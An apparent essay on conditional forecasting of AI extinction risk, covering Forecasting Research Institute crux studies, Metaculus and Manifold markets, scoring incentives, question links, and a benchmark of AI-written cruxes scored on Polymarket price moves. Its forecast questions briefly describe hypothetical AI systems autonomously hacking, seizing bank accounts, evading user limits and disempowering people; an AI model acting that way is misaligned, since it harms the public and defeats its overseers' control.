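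Rosenberg and colleagues' own example contradicts their suggestion that a large disagreement may rule out a powerful single crux, because people who had one would already disagree less. In the example, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so learning whether it happens would remove 99% of their disagreement. The institute did not find a crux like this, but one was mathematically possible.

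The most troubling possibility is that the stated conditional forecasts are unreliable. In the ten-minute round, the worriers' median forecast of catastrophe was 37% if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. When the institute asked for about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, so an event that had seemed to raise the risk now seemed to lower it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. The worriers' median probability that the evaluator crux would happen also fell between the two rounds, from 40% to 25%.

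Worriers generally said that new AI policies would not change their forecasts much, but several of them lowered their forecasts substantially during the project because of growing political attention to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. This does not strictly contradict what they said, since political attention is not the same as a particular policy, but it suggests that people can underestimate how much such news will affect them.

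Some researchers doubt that a single probability is the right thing to ask for. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not. This would distinguish a sceptic who has good reasons to expect safety from one who sees little evidence either way and starts from a low base rate. Both might say 0.1%, but new evidence should probably change the second sceptic's estimate more.

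These problems make the exact ranking of the cruxes doubtful, and the institute found that many were not reliably better than others. It is harder to dismiss the broader finding that no single near-term question would settle the dispute. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the worriers' median forecast more than any other event in the study, but only to 2%, about 20 times the sceptics' 0.1%. Both groups gave such a solution only a 5% chance by 2030.

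## The AI extinction questions put to Metaculus and Manifold users

The Forecasting Research Institute opened its questions to the public in August 2024, when it published the conditional trees report. Only eight superforecasters had answered most of the questions, and the institute wanted to see how larger crowds' forecasts would compare. McCaslin and colleagues asked Metaculus users to forecast the ultimate question, four of the most informative cruxes, and four conditional pairs, each linking a crux to the ultimate question.

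On Manifold, the institute created separate markets for the same five questions. It also created a single market on extinction, *Conditional on the following events*, instead of pairs. This market has two answers for each crux, which resolve according to the other five markets.

On Metaculus, the ultimate question is lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024). In October 2025, the forecast was 2%, with 76 forecasters. According to the researcher Rose Hadshar, superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament put the chance of AI extinction at 0.38%, and experts put it at 3%.

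Metaculus users are more divided than one would guess from the 2%. In January 2025, when 44 people had forecast, Metaculus showed a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. If the mean counts everyone equally, the half with the higher forecasts must have averaged at least 37%.

An older question by jzima (2017) about human extinction from any cause by 2100 stood at 1% in November 2025. AI can't be more likely to cause extinction than all causes together, but the AI question also counts outcomes with up to 4,999 survivors. That, or rounding, could explain the difference.

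### How the cruxes resolve

The disempowerment crux kept its thresholds for frozen assets, voting, travel, internet access, housing and jobs. On Metaculus, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 7.9% in January 2025, with 16 forecasters. Five traders had put Manifold's market of the same title at 34%. One Manifold user objected that the title sounds more like AI taking over a national government than anything in the criteria. A forecaster who reads only the title will probably think the event less likely, and much more alarming, than one who has also read the rules.

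The revenue crux resolves Yes if revenue from deep learning at least doubles over every two-year period from 2023 to 2030, which would multiply it about elevenfold. According to Manifold's *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?*, only one of three named market-research firms has to report this growth, even if the others disagree, so the answer could depend on how the most optimistic firm defines deep learning. Three Manifold traders put the chance of Yes at 25% in April 2025. In September, 29 Metaculus forecasters put it at 40%, after a 21-point move in one week.

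The power-seeking crux covers AI systems that cost at least $5 million to develop. It resolves Yes if developers try to disable or destroy such a system after it has autonomously done at least one of seven things, such as hacking, taking over a bank account or trying to get around limits set by its users. Manifold's version has "due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior" in its title, but its criteria require only that the attempt come after the behavior. Under a literal reading, the question could resolve Yes because a company retired an old model for commercial reasons, if the model had once attempted a cyberattack. Twelve forecasters on Metaculus gave the crux 70% in October 2024, and eight traders on Manifold gave it 66% in May 2025.

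The institute turned the remaining crux into a conditional question. In the study, the crux was a single event in which AI killed more than a million people and the world responded badly. In *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), Metaculus users forecast only whether the response will be insufficient, assuming the deaths occur. Their forecast rose from 75% in December 2024 to 80% in October 2025, but neither figure measures the probability of such a disaster. If the disaster never happens, Metaculus will presumably annul both branches of the pair built on this question.

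### Do the probabilities fit together?

The table applies the law of total probability to Manifold's conditional prices from May 2026. The probabilities of the cruxes come from markets on the cruxes themselves, at earlier dates.

| Crux (c) | P(c) | Extinction if c | Extinction if not c | Implied overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI locks many people out of accounts, voting or travel | 34% | 34% | 8% | 17% |
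| Deep learning revenue keeps doubling | 25% | 13% | 5% | 7% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 66% | 45% | 13% | 34% |

The three numbers in the last column should be the same. The conditional prices conflict with each other for almost any probabilities of the cruxes, so the different dates can't explain the disagreement. The revenue answers imply an overall chance of extinction between 5% and 13%, while the power-seeking answers imply one between 13% and 45%. The ranges overlap only at 13%, which would require certainty that revenue will keep doubling and that developers will never shut down a power-seeking system.

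Two people had traded a total of 230 mana in the conditional market, worth about 30 US cents at the rate the running-mate trader paid.

The updates implied on Manifold are closer to those of the institute's experts than to those of its superforecasters. Disempowerment would multiply the implied chance of extinction by 2 on Manifold, by an average of 1.9 among the experts and by an average of 13.4 among the superforecasters. For the power-seeking crux, the multiples are 1.3 on Manifold, 1.4 for the experts and 2.4 for the superforecasters. With only two traders, the resemblance to the experts could easily be a coincidence.

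The million-deaths crux has the largest gap. Traders gave extinction a 66% chance if AI kills a million people and the response is insufficient, and a 4% chance if the response is sufficient. These two forecasts do not determine an overall probability of extinction, because neither covers the case where AI never kills a million people.

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of the forecasts on the four Metaculus pairs. If those forecasts are coherent with the forecasts on the cruxes, the ceiling on P(U|c) limits how much a crux can multiply the chance of extinction to 1/P(c). Disempowerment is forecast at 7.9%, so its limit is 12.7, just below the superforecasters' average of 13.4. The power-seeking crux is forecast at 70%, so its limit is only 1.4.

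Metaculus users could therefore agree with the experts about the power-seeking crux only if they think nearly all the extinction risk is in futures where developers shut down such a system. To agree coherently with the superforecasters' 2.4, they would have to give the shutdown a lower probability, because an event they already expect can't raise their estimate of the risk by much. If the shutdown never happened, however, a forecaster who started at 2% could coherently move anywhere from zero to 6.7%.

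### What a forecaster can gain

A proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when Metaculus annuls a branch because its condition failed. This no longer holds if extinction itself prevents anyone from receiving a score. Let S(q, no) be the score for forecasting q when humanity survives. The expected score is then

P(U) × 0 + P(not U) × S(q, no).

If humanity survives, forecasters score highest by having put the probability of extinction at zero, whatever they believe. On Metaculus's Baseline scale, someone who honestly forecasts 17% until 2100 then scores 73 points, while someone who forecasts 0.1% scores almost 100.

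Manifold has the same problem, because a Yes share pays out only when its owner is dead, so nobody gains by holding one until the market resolves. That should push the price to zero, but anyone who buys No has to wait until 2100 to be paid. A No share bought for 0.70 mana in 2026 returns 43% by then, or less than 0.5% a year. The price can therefore stay at 30% even if every trader thinks that is far too high.

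*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, makes both points and says that extinction markets trade more like opinion polls. A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* called them "mana-weighted polls". Traders can still profit by selling to each other before 2100, but this rewards them for predicting opinion about extinction.

The conditional questions weaken the incentives further. At most four of the eight branches on Metaculus can ever be scored, and only three if AI never kills a million people. Forecasters may have to wait until 2100 for those scores.

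Scrooge McDuck proposes betting on smaller AI disasters instead. Deaths from plagues and wars roughly follow a power law, in which the largest events are far deadlier than middling ones, and prices for AI disasters of different sizes might show a similar curve. This would help less if AI went directly from killing a few people to killing everyone. Some people expect that, but Scrooge McDuck thinks they have too little evidence to be confident. He also has no settled rule for classifying cases such as a plague that people design with AI's help.

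Asking about smaller disasters does not entirely remove the problem of collecting the winnings. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which requires the deaths to occur within three months, stood at 5%, with seven traders. A commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected that in most such cases AI would kill everyone. A Yes bet would then pay only in the much narrower case where about half a billion people die and Manifold can still settle bets.

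Another approach is to judge the risk in hindsight. The creator of the Manifold question *If humanity survives to 2100* plans to poll experts in that year on what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. Seventeen traders put the answer at 38%.

This lets people collect on a high estimate, but survival could bias the answer. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 60% or 10%, so that the right estimate today is 35%. Humanity survives 40% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second. If experts in 2100 can tell which case they were in, their expected answer is

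(0.40 × 60% + 0.90 × 10%) / (0.40 + 0.90) = 25%.

They would give 35% only if they ignored what they had learned since 2023. The market also depends on somebody running the poll, and one user asked what would happen if its creator had died by then.

Without a reward, accuracy depends on people's wish to be honest, be useful or protect their reputations. Metaculus' *FAQ* describes prediction as a skill that people can improve through regular practice and quantitative feedback. One hopeful view is that forecasters who have spent years building good habits on ordinary questions, including honesty, may well keep them on the extinction questions, even with nothing to gain.

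The January 2025 forecasts give this view some support. If everyone had been trying to maximise their score, the mean would have been close to zero, not 19%. But some of the high forecasts could have come from people who wanted to raise the alarm, and even honest forecasters may not be accurate. Feedback on elections and product launches probably does little to help anyone tell a 0.2% chance of extinction from a 2% chance.

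*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not use such estimates to justify burdensome measures, such as restricting the open release of AI models. It does not object to the forecasts as research, or to companies using them. The objection to government use applies more strongly to the ultimate question, on which forecasters lack feedback, than to the cruxes, most of which people should be able to check.

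### Yudkowsky's market on a good outcome

Questions of this kind have other difficulties besides low participation. Yudkowsky's earlier Manifold market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?*, had 593 traders and about 370,000 mana in trading volume by February 2026, but it closes in 2200. An outcome counts as okay if it achieves at least 20% of the value that the best possible use of advanced AI would have achieved, and if existing humans avoid death and other awful fates.

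The leading answer, at 19%, was that a fairly simple way of training AI to be kind works. The second, at 18%, was that AI progresses gradually enough for people to solve each problem before it becomes catastrophic. The probabilities of all the answers add up to about 100% because they assume an okay outcome, so they don't measure how likely that outcome is. Yudkowsky warns on the page that listing many ways for things to go well can make a good outcome seem more likely than it is.

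One trader thought the market would predict poorly because "you can't collect if you're dead". This is less of a problem here than for extinction questions, because the bets count only if existing humans survive. Death removes the reward only when the bets would have been called off anyway, so the break-even price of each answer is still its probability given an okay outcome.

The long wait remains a problem, and so does deciding which answer is correct. Traders pointed out that several answers overlap, and one expected people to start arguing over which had come true before any of them had. At one point, traders in a related market put the chance that Yudkowsky's market would resolve N/A at 29%. Prices can also change a lot with few new traders. The answer about gradual progress rose from 8% to 18% while the number of traders on Manifold grew from 559 to 593.

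Some people were not betting to make a profit. A user called Krantz said that these bets were mainly meant to convey information to people with influence over research. On Manifold's twin market, where users write their own answers, the two highest prices were 15% for "We create a truth economy", which linked to a market by Krantz, and 14% for "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz". One person's cause reached the top even though the market had 349 traders.

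### The cruxes in late 2026

None of the four cruxes the institute posted seems to have resolved. Manifold still showed prices for all eight conditional answers in May 2026, and Metaculus still listed the series in July. The deadline for the disempowerment crux is the end of 2029. The revenue crux can't resolve Yes before the figures for 2030 are available, but it could resolve No sooner if all three firms report that revenue less than doubled over any two-year period.

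The power-seeking crux is probably the closest to resolving Yes, though this depends on how strictly people read it. If retiring any model that has attempted one of the listed behaviours counts, the condition is very easy to meet. The title implies that developers must shut the system down because of what it did, which would make the crux a much better warning sign.

The main crux in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also seems unresolved. METR or a similar group has until the end of 2030 to report all three dangerous abilities, so the question can stay open while AI systems improve at each one.

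Another crux in that project was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of AI extinction at 5% or more. The closest recent figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), where experts gave a catastrophe involving AI a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. These figures come from different forecasters and cover earlier dates, so they can't settle the crux, but they are not a sign that superforecasters have moved to 5% or more.

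Nobody seems to have recorded whether participants in either study changed their forecasts as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues proposed a follow-up, but it would start only when questions begin to resolve in 2030. The Metaculus forecast rose from 1% to 2% during 2025, but this doesn't show that participants changed their minds, because the number of forecasters grew from 44 to 76 and the newcomers may have been more worried.

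The institute's dashboard, launched in September 2026, tracks forecasts of catastrophic risks by a group of leading AI models in close to real time, which may make such changes easier to follow. Researchers could ask the models for P(U|c) now and compare it with their forecast of U after c happens. This would test the models' conditional forecasts, not those of the people in the original studies. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and he puts conditional forecasts first on his list of what they have yet to master.

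## Metaculus question links

A conditional pair takes some work to answer, and Metaculus can score at most one of its branches. In August 2025 Metaculus introduced question links, an experimental feature that gives users a quicker way to relate two questions. A user can state that one question bears on another without giving a probability for either branch.

A link runs from an upstream question to a downstream one, much as a conditional pair has a parent and a child. Users can link any type of question except multiple choice, whereas the parent in a conditional pair must be a yes-or-no question. For example, someone could link a question about next year's inflation rate to one about interest rates. Hickman, the Metaculus employee who writes on LessWrong as Molly, announced a contest for links in February 2026. She did not explain in the announcement how users record a link's strength or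 whether it is causal, or whether other people can see the link.

Even a link labelled "strong" gives less information than two conditional probabilities, which determine how far a forecast should move. The port forecaster from the first section gives a missed cargo target a 30% chance if there is a strike and 5% if there is none. If news raises the chance of a strike from 20% to 50%, and her conditional forecasts stay the same, the chance of a missed target rises from 10% to

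0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 17.5%.

Someone who knows only that strikes make a missed target more likely has to guess the size of the change.

That vagueness can be useful, because the formula fails when the news also affects the target directly. Suppose the port's operator goes bankrupt and closes the docks. A strike is now very unlikely, so the formula lowers the chance of a missed target to about 5%, when it should be close to 100%. A person or a language model reading the news can detect that the usual relationship no longer holds.

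### A bot for each participant

The contest was part of the Metaculus Cup, a regular forecasting tournament. From 6 February 2026, Metaculus promised to run a bot for every Cup participant who created at least one link. The bots all worked the same way, but each used only its own participant's links, and a baseline bot used no links.

Participants could link Cup questions to each other or link outside questions to them, and could add or change links throughout the tournament. Each bot forecast daily on the Cup questions and on any questions linked to them. When a bot changed its forecast on an upstream question, it took that change into account in its forecasts on the downstream questions. Hickman told participants that their network of links would become "the bot's world model".

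Prizes from the $5,000 pool depended on each bot's total Peer score against the baseline bot at the end of the Cup. A bot's forecasts matched the baseline on any question without links, so their scores could differ only on linked questions. Hickman encouraged people to create links early and to aim for both quality and quantity.

Metaculus doesn't seem to have published the results. In July 2026, its AI forecasting news page had no post about them, although it included several analyses of other bot competitions.

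BenWilson (2026) reports in *AI Forecasting in 2026* that one of Metaculus's standard bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the Cup. But it also ranked 33rd against the 54 most frequent forecasters, which suggests that committed forecasters still had knowledge that a bot could use.

### What the contest could show

Because all the bots worked the same way, the contest was a fair test of whether a person's links improved a bot's forecasts. The difficulty is noise, as Hickman acknowledged in the announcement.

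Suppose a participant's links move a bot's forecast from 60% to 70% on a question, and 70% is the correct probability. The bot's Peer score against the baseline is +15 if the answer is Yes and −29 if it is No. It gains about 2 points per question on average, with a standard deviation of about 20. Over 50 independent questions of this kind, the bot would still finish behind the baseline more than a fifth of the time. It would take about 350 questions for its expected total lead to be twice the standard deviation of that lead.

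A bot with bad links can also beat the baseline by luck. If 60% had been the right forecast, moving to 70% would lower the bot's score by about 2 points a question on average. But if 20 such bots made independent mistakes, four or five would still be likely to beat the baseline over 50 questions. Hickman mentions no penalty for scoring below the baseline, so participants risked little by adding doubtful links.

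Changing what a bot reads may also have little effect on its forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a separate tournament in early 2026 in which eleven bots used the same language model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools. Their scores were so close that chance could explain the differences.

If a bot clearly beat the baseline, it would be hard to tell why. The participant might have understood how two events were related, or the link might simply have prompted the bot to do more research. Metaculus could separate these explanations by running another bot with the same linked questions but no information about which was upstream. It could also rerun a successful bot with one link removed at a time to find out which links mattered.

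The contest did not compare links with conditional probabilities. A comparison would require some participants to give both and Metaculus to run one bot on each. A season of Cup questions would also provide little evidence about links to events decades away, where people most need help with their reasoning.

### Forecasts as the parameters of a model

Hickman had explained the thinking behind this kind of network in April 2025, in the essay she published as Molly. She and Rajashree Agrawal, who developed the ideas together, divide forecasting problems into three levels. The first covers phenomena such as the weather, which scientists understand well enough to model mathematically. The second covers elections and economic indicators, which are harder to model but familiar enough that combining people's forecasts works well. The third covers new technologies, where experts disagree even about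 what causes what.

For the last group, a single probability is little help in understanding why someone holds a view. Hickman and Agrawal propose asking for a series of related forecasts, each of which is a parameter that a person can adjust in a model of the world. Someone starts with U, names an event that matters to it, forecasts U with and without that event, and then repeats the process for that event. The result is a network that other people can inspect.

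They can also borrow it. In the essay, Jane's network contains a crux that the narrator has never considered. The narrator can add the crux to her own model. Or she can keep the whole structure of Jane's model, which the essay calls Jane's decomposition, and insert her own probabilities.

Suppose Jane thinks the port has a 20% chance of missing its target, mainly because its new cranes may arrive late. The port forecaster had not thought about the cranes. She agrees with Jane about what a delay would mean but thinks it is less likely:

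| | Jane | Port forecaster, using Jane's model |
|---|---|---|
| Cranes arrive late | 50% | 20% |
| Missed target if late | 35% | 35% |
| Missed target if on time | 5% | 5% |
| Missed target overall | 20% | 11% |

Changing one number lowers Jane's forecast from 20% to 11%, close to the forecaster's original 10%. So they disagree almost entirely about the delivery date, and a call to the manufacturer might settle the disagreement.

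Hickman and Agrawal say that people find it much easier to correct a flawed model than to build one. This is probably true, but someone who borrows a model may also miss whatever it leaves out. If neither Jane nor the port forecaster has thought about storms, filling in Jane's numbers will not reveal the omission. Combining models is also more work than borrowing one. With strikes and late cranes in the same model, the port forecaster needs seven probabilities instead of three, because a strike might matter less if the cranes were late anyway.

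### When people reject each other's cruxes

A more basic difficulty is that two people may divide the world up differently, so one tree may not suit everyone. In the essay, Arjun sees a government's performance in two crises as nearly the same question, while Bernice considers each crisis separately. Hickman and Agrawal call the basic concepts behind such views "primitives".

Conditional pairs can hide this kind of disagreement completely. Suppose the crises are a flood and an epidemic, and U is the government losing the next election. Arjun and Bernice hold these views:

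| Crises the government handles badly | Arjun's chance of this | Arjun's forecast of U | Bernice's chance of this | Bernice's forecast of U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| Only one | 0% | None | 50% | 20% |
| Neither | 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Both of them put U at 20% overall. On a conditional pair about the flood, both would answer 30% if the government handles it badly and 10% if it does not, and they would give the same answers about the epidemic. Readers could not tell from these answers that the two disagree. If the government handles the flood badly, Arjun would stay at 30% however it handles the epidemic, while Bernice could still move to 20% or 40%.

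A network of links could reveal the difference without any probabilities, because Arjun would link the two crises to each other and Bernice would not. The contest allowed for such differences, since each participant's bot used a separate network. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate project, everyone had to forecast on the same list of cruxes. This makes people's answers easy to compare, but someone may call a crux irrelevant when they really object to how it divides up the problem.

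### Competitions to write conditions

Metaculus has also considered rewarding people for finding good conditions. Chevalier, a Metaculus employee, proposed "conditional writing tournaments" in plans accompanying a rewrite of the site. Forecasters and experts would compete to find plausible events that would greatly change forecasts of an important outcome. In the Conditional Cup, participants had only forecast on pairs that Metaculus gave them. Metaculus doesn't seem to have run a writing tournament yet.

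The organisers could award prizes as soon as the forecasts were in, even if the outcome was decades away. But the prizes would depend on what forecasters believed about a condition, which a contestant could exploit. The easiest way is to write a condition that already contains the outcome, such as "the port misses its target and its director resigns". Hickman and Agrawal rule out cruxes that overlap with the ultimate question in this way.

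Choosing the entry with the largest estimated gap also favours overestimates. Suppose 100 conditions would each change the forecast by 5 points, but a small panel's estimates of the change are typically off by 5 points. The highest estimate will probably be around 17 points. The organisers should therefore ask a second panel about the leading entries before awarding a prize.

A large gap may not reflect a causal effect, because a common cause can distort the comparison. Chevalier wanted contestants to find interventions as well as warning signs, and recognised that the main challenge would be identifying conditions free of this confounding.

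Chevalier suggests forecasting in stages, from an intervention to a short-term proxy and from the proxy to the outcome. Suppose a bonus for dockworkers would cut the chance of a strike from 20% to 8%. With the port forecaster's other numbers, the chance of a missed target would fall from 10% to 7%. People would soon learn whether a strike followed the bonus. But the calculation assumes that the 30% and 5% reflect the causal effect of a strike, and that the bonus affects cargo only by preventing strikes. If the port paid for the bonus by cancelling the new cranes, the chance of a missed target could be much higher than 7%.

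### Questions that nobody can resolve

Chevalier's more radical proposal is for Metaculus to ask directly about causal effects. Forecasters would estimate how much a strike would change the likelihood of a missed target, rather than how likely a missed target is if there is a strike. Nobody could resolve such a question, because nobody can observe the port in the same year both with and without a strike. Chevalier argues that the question would still benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, and that Metaculus could give more weight to better forecasters.

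This would be much closer to what a decision maker wants to know. It would avoid confounding and decision selection bias, at least for forecasters who understood the question. An unlikely condition would no longer weaken the incentives on one branch, and forecasters would not have to wait for anything to happen.

The drawback is that nobody would have a financial or competitive reason to answer carefully, and nobody would find out which answers were wrong. A biased crowd could stay biased indefinitely. People who supported a policy could exaggerate its benefits without harming their records.

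Giving more weight to good forecasters may help less than Chevalier hopes. In the vitamin D example, someone who doesn't know whether the pills do any good could still use people's vitamin D levels to improve forecasts of who will die. Success on ordinary questions depends mostly on knowing which things are correlated, so a good record may not identify the people who best understand causes. Randomised trials offer a better test, because they measure average causal effects. Metaculus could ask people to forecast the results of trials that haven't reported yet, and give more weight to those who do well.

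There are other ways to reward a judgement that can't be scored against an outcome of its own. In a student competition with Metaculus, RAND gave prizes for strong comments on the factors that might drive events, as well as for accuracy. This encourages people to explain themselves, though it may favour persuasive writers over those who are right. The question links contest paid for links according to how much they improved forecasts that Metaculus could score. It would reward a useful warning sign as much as a cause, so a winning link would not be evidence of a causal effect.

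Forecasts can be checked for consistency with each other without knowing any outcomes. FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasters, found that AI agents with more consistent forecasts were also more accurate. It argues that when each forecast is reasonable on its own, the set can be consistent but wrong only if all the forecasts err in a coordinated way. But such errors are a real danger with causal questions, where one mistaken theory could lead to a whole set of consistent answers. FutureSearch also points out that an agent that answered 50% to everything would be perfectly consistent but useless.

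Asking for a causal estimate alongside a conditional pair would make some mistakes easier to find. The port forecaster's two probabilities differ by 25 points. If she says a strike itself adds only 15, she must attribute the other 10 to something that makes both strikes and missed targets more likely, such as falling trade. Metaculus could score her forecast on the branch that happened, and other forecasters could check whether trade had fallen before previous strikes.

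## Testing AI-written cruxes against market movements

The conditional trees study measured value of information (VOI) by asking people how far an event would move their forecasts. Market prices show how far opinion actually moves when the event happens. *CruxBench*, published in September 2026 by Hui Dai, Lina Piao and colleagues, some of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, uses these price movements to test how well AI models write cruxes. The institute had previously relied on hour-long interviews with experts for this task.

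### From a question to a score

The researchers started with more than 108,000 markets on Polymarket and kept 293 that had resolved. They removed markets on sports, crypto and weather, along with any that were short-lived, thinly traded or nearly certain throughout. For each remaining market, they picked a random window of up to 30 days, starting no earlier than September 2025.

Eight AI models then each wrote one crux per market, which had to resolve within the window. They had up to ten news articles from before the window began and could not search the web. They were told not to repeat the market's question with an earlier deadline.

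Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the news for each crux's answer and the moment it became public, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked the times. Human reviewers checked about 20 cruxes from each model and agreed with both the answer and the date in 92.6% of cases. Claude could not resolve 5% to 14% of the cruxes, depending on the model that wrote them. The researchers scored these as zero so that models gained nothing by writing vague questions.

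The researchers scored each resolved crux by the divergence between the market's average price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved and the average in the 24 hours after. Polymarket's displayed price is the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, so it can change without a trade. The researchers therefore gave less weight to price changes when few people were trading.

### Why one answer is not enough

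VOI is the average divergence across a crux's two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, but only one answer turns out to be true. The table continues the example of the port forecaster, whose crux is the dockworkers' strike. The last column shows how much the entropy of her forecast falls.

| What happens | Chance | Divergence | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 20% | 0.222 bits | −0.412 bits |
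| No strike | 80% | 0.024 bits | 0.183 bits |
| Weighted average | | 0.064 bits | 0.064 bits |

If there is no strike, an observer sees a divergence of 0.024 bits, well under half of the crux's true value. If there is a strike, the observer sees 0.222 bits, more than three times the true value. But among 100 ports in the same position, about 20 would have strikes, and the average divergence would be close to the true value of 0.064 bits. Nobody needs to estimate the chance of a strike or guess what would have happened otherwise. The method also works if every port has a different crux, but it then gives only the average value of the cruxes.

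This requires prices to behave as rational beliefs should, so that nobody can predict which way they will move. Let p be the price before the news, p′ the price after it, and H the entropy. Then

D(p′, p) = H(p) − H(p′) − (p′ − p) log₂(p/(1 − p)).

If p′ equals p on average, the last term averages to zero, and the divergence and the fall in entropy have the same mean. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) prove a general version of this result in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, for measures that reflect the value of news in some decision. Dai and colleagues use the divergence partly because it usually varies less. In the port example, the fall in entropy has three times the standard deviation, so estimating the mean with the same precision would take nine times as many cruxes.

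Traders who overreact to news would inflate the scores. If news of a strike moved the forecast to 40% when 30% was correct, the average divergence would rise from 0.064 to 0.109 bits, even though the strike was no more informative.

The Polymarket prices showed no sign of this. The researchers sorted about 2,100 price changes into ten groups by starting price. In every group, the average price after the change was within one percentage point of the average before.

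### Stated and observed updates

According to Aina, Amelio and Brütt's *Contingent Belief Updating* (2023), what someone says they would believe after receiving some news should equal what they believe once it arrives. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues gave reason to doubt that people meet this standard. In the election experiment, students who only supposed the first result had an average squared error of 0.25, no better than always answering 50%, compared with 0.18 for those who saw it.

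Zhao and colleagues suggest that the students may have been unable to imagine really believing the news. They ask whether you could predict everything else you would believe if you learned that lions were roaming your neighbourhood. Forecasters who had to imagine AI systems locking people out of their bank accounts faced a similar difficulty.

Watching what people do avoids this problem, but individuals can also overreact to real news. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the fact that a rational person's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as their uncertainty falls. Someone who keeps switching between 30% and 70% without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise. Among more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, beliefs moved about 20% too much. In sports markets on Betfair, movement and the fall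 in uncertainty were nearly equal after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

This supports using prices from busy markets instead of tracking individual forecasters. However, prices can only show how traders reacted to past events, while forecasters can be asked about 2070.

### Slightly better than a random moment

Dai and colleagues compared the models' choice of moment in each window with a random choice and with the moment that had the largest price movement in hindsight.

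| Cruxes or moments from | Average score | Average price change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 bits | 2.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 bits | 2.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 bits | 2.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 bits | 2.0 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 bits | 2.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 bits | 1.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 bits | 1.9 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 bits | 1.9 points |
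| Random moment | 0.007 bits | 1.9 points |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 bits | 13.1 points |

Only the top three models scored significantly higher than random timing. The researchers did not correct for testing eight models, and after a strict correction, at most Claude Opus 4.6's result would remain significant. The hindsight figure is not a realistic target, since many of the largest price movements came from surprises or noise.

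A random moment scores above zero because other news is always moving the market. The models' scores include this ordinary movement too, so Claude's cruxes probably account for only about 0.009 of its 0.016 bits. On a market priced at 30%, 0.009 bits would be about 1% of the uncertainty.

The averages are so small that one event can matter a lot. One market was about whether the K-pop group NewJeans, which was in a contract dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. The price rose sharply when the group announced its return, and four models scored 0.50 bits. This market accounts for more than a quarter of GPT-5.4's lead over random timing. Llama 3.1 8B also scored 0.50, while Claude Opus 4.6, which had written a crux about a court appeal, scored 0.05.

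The models' scores correlated at 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The exact order of the models is also uncertain. Scoring them by the fall in entropy instead should give the same averages over enough cruxes, but it put GPT-3.5 Turbo fourth and GPT-5.4 sixth.

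Stronger models have come out since, but Dai and colleagues could not fairly test the latest ones on these markets because training data covering late 2025 may include what happened. A live test would avoid this problem, but they have not yet run one. If the correlation holds, newer models should do better, though nobody knows by how much.

### Arrested or charged

Small differences in wording can greatly affect the score. In October 2025 thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, and Polymarket opened a market on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect. DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged.

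Police arrested two suspects on 25 October, and the price rose from about 24% to about 43%. Claude's crux resolved that day and scored 0.135 bits. Prosecutors brought charges four days later, after the market had reacted to the arrests, so DeepSeek's crux scored only 0.002 bits.

Claude's crux was more useful to someone waiting for the earliest sign, but DeepSeek's was not 60 times less informative in the Forecasting Research Institute's sense. If someone had learned on 21 October that police would arrest a suspect and prosecutors would charge them, they would have learned almost everything in Claude's crux and a little more. *CruxBench* rewards cruxes that resolve when the news first breaks, while the institute's survey measured how much people expected to learn from the answer, whenever it came.

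The same wording problem came up throughout the test. When two very similar cruxes both had numerical thresholds, the thresholds differed 84% of the time. About a quarter of very similar pairs resolved differently. The institute's team spent much of its time on such details when turning experts' ideas into questions, and these results suggest the effort was worthwhile.

Nearly two thirds of the cruxes resolved No because nothing happened before the deadline. Their scores mostly reflect other news from that day. This makes the results noisier, but it need not lower the average much. Suppose the dockworkers could strike on any day of a month. Each day without a strike lowers the port forecaster's probability slightly, from 10% at the start to 5% at the end, so a No on the last day scores almost nothing. But a strike near the end of the month would raise her forecast from about 5% to 30%, which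 scores 0.47 bits instead of 0.22. Over all the possible dates, the average score is about 0.063 bits, nearly the full 0.064.

More of the value is lost when news arrives in stages, as it did with the Louvre charges. If union leaders called a vote and members backed a strike, much of the price movement would come before the strike began.

### Do the answers improve forecasts?

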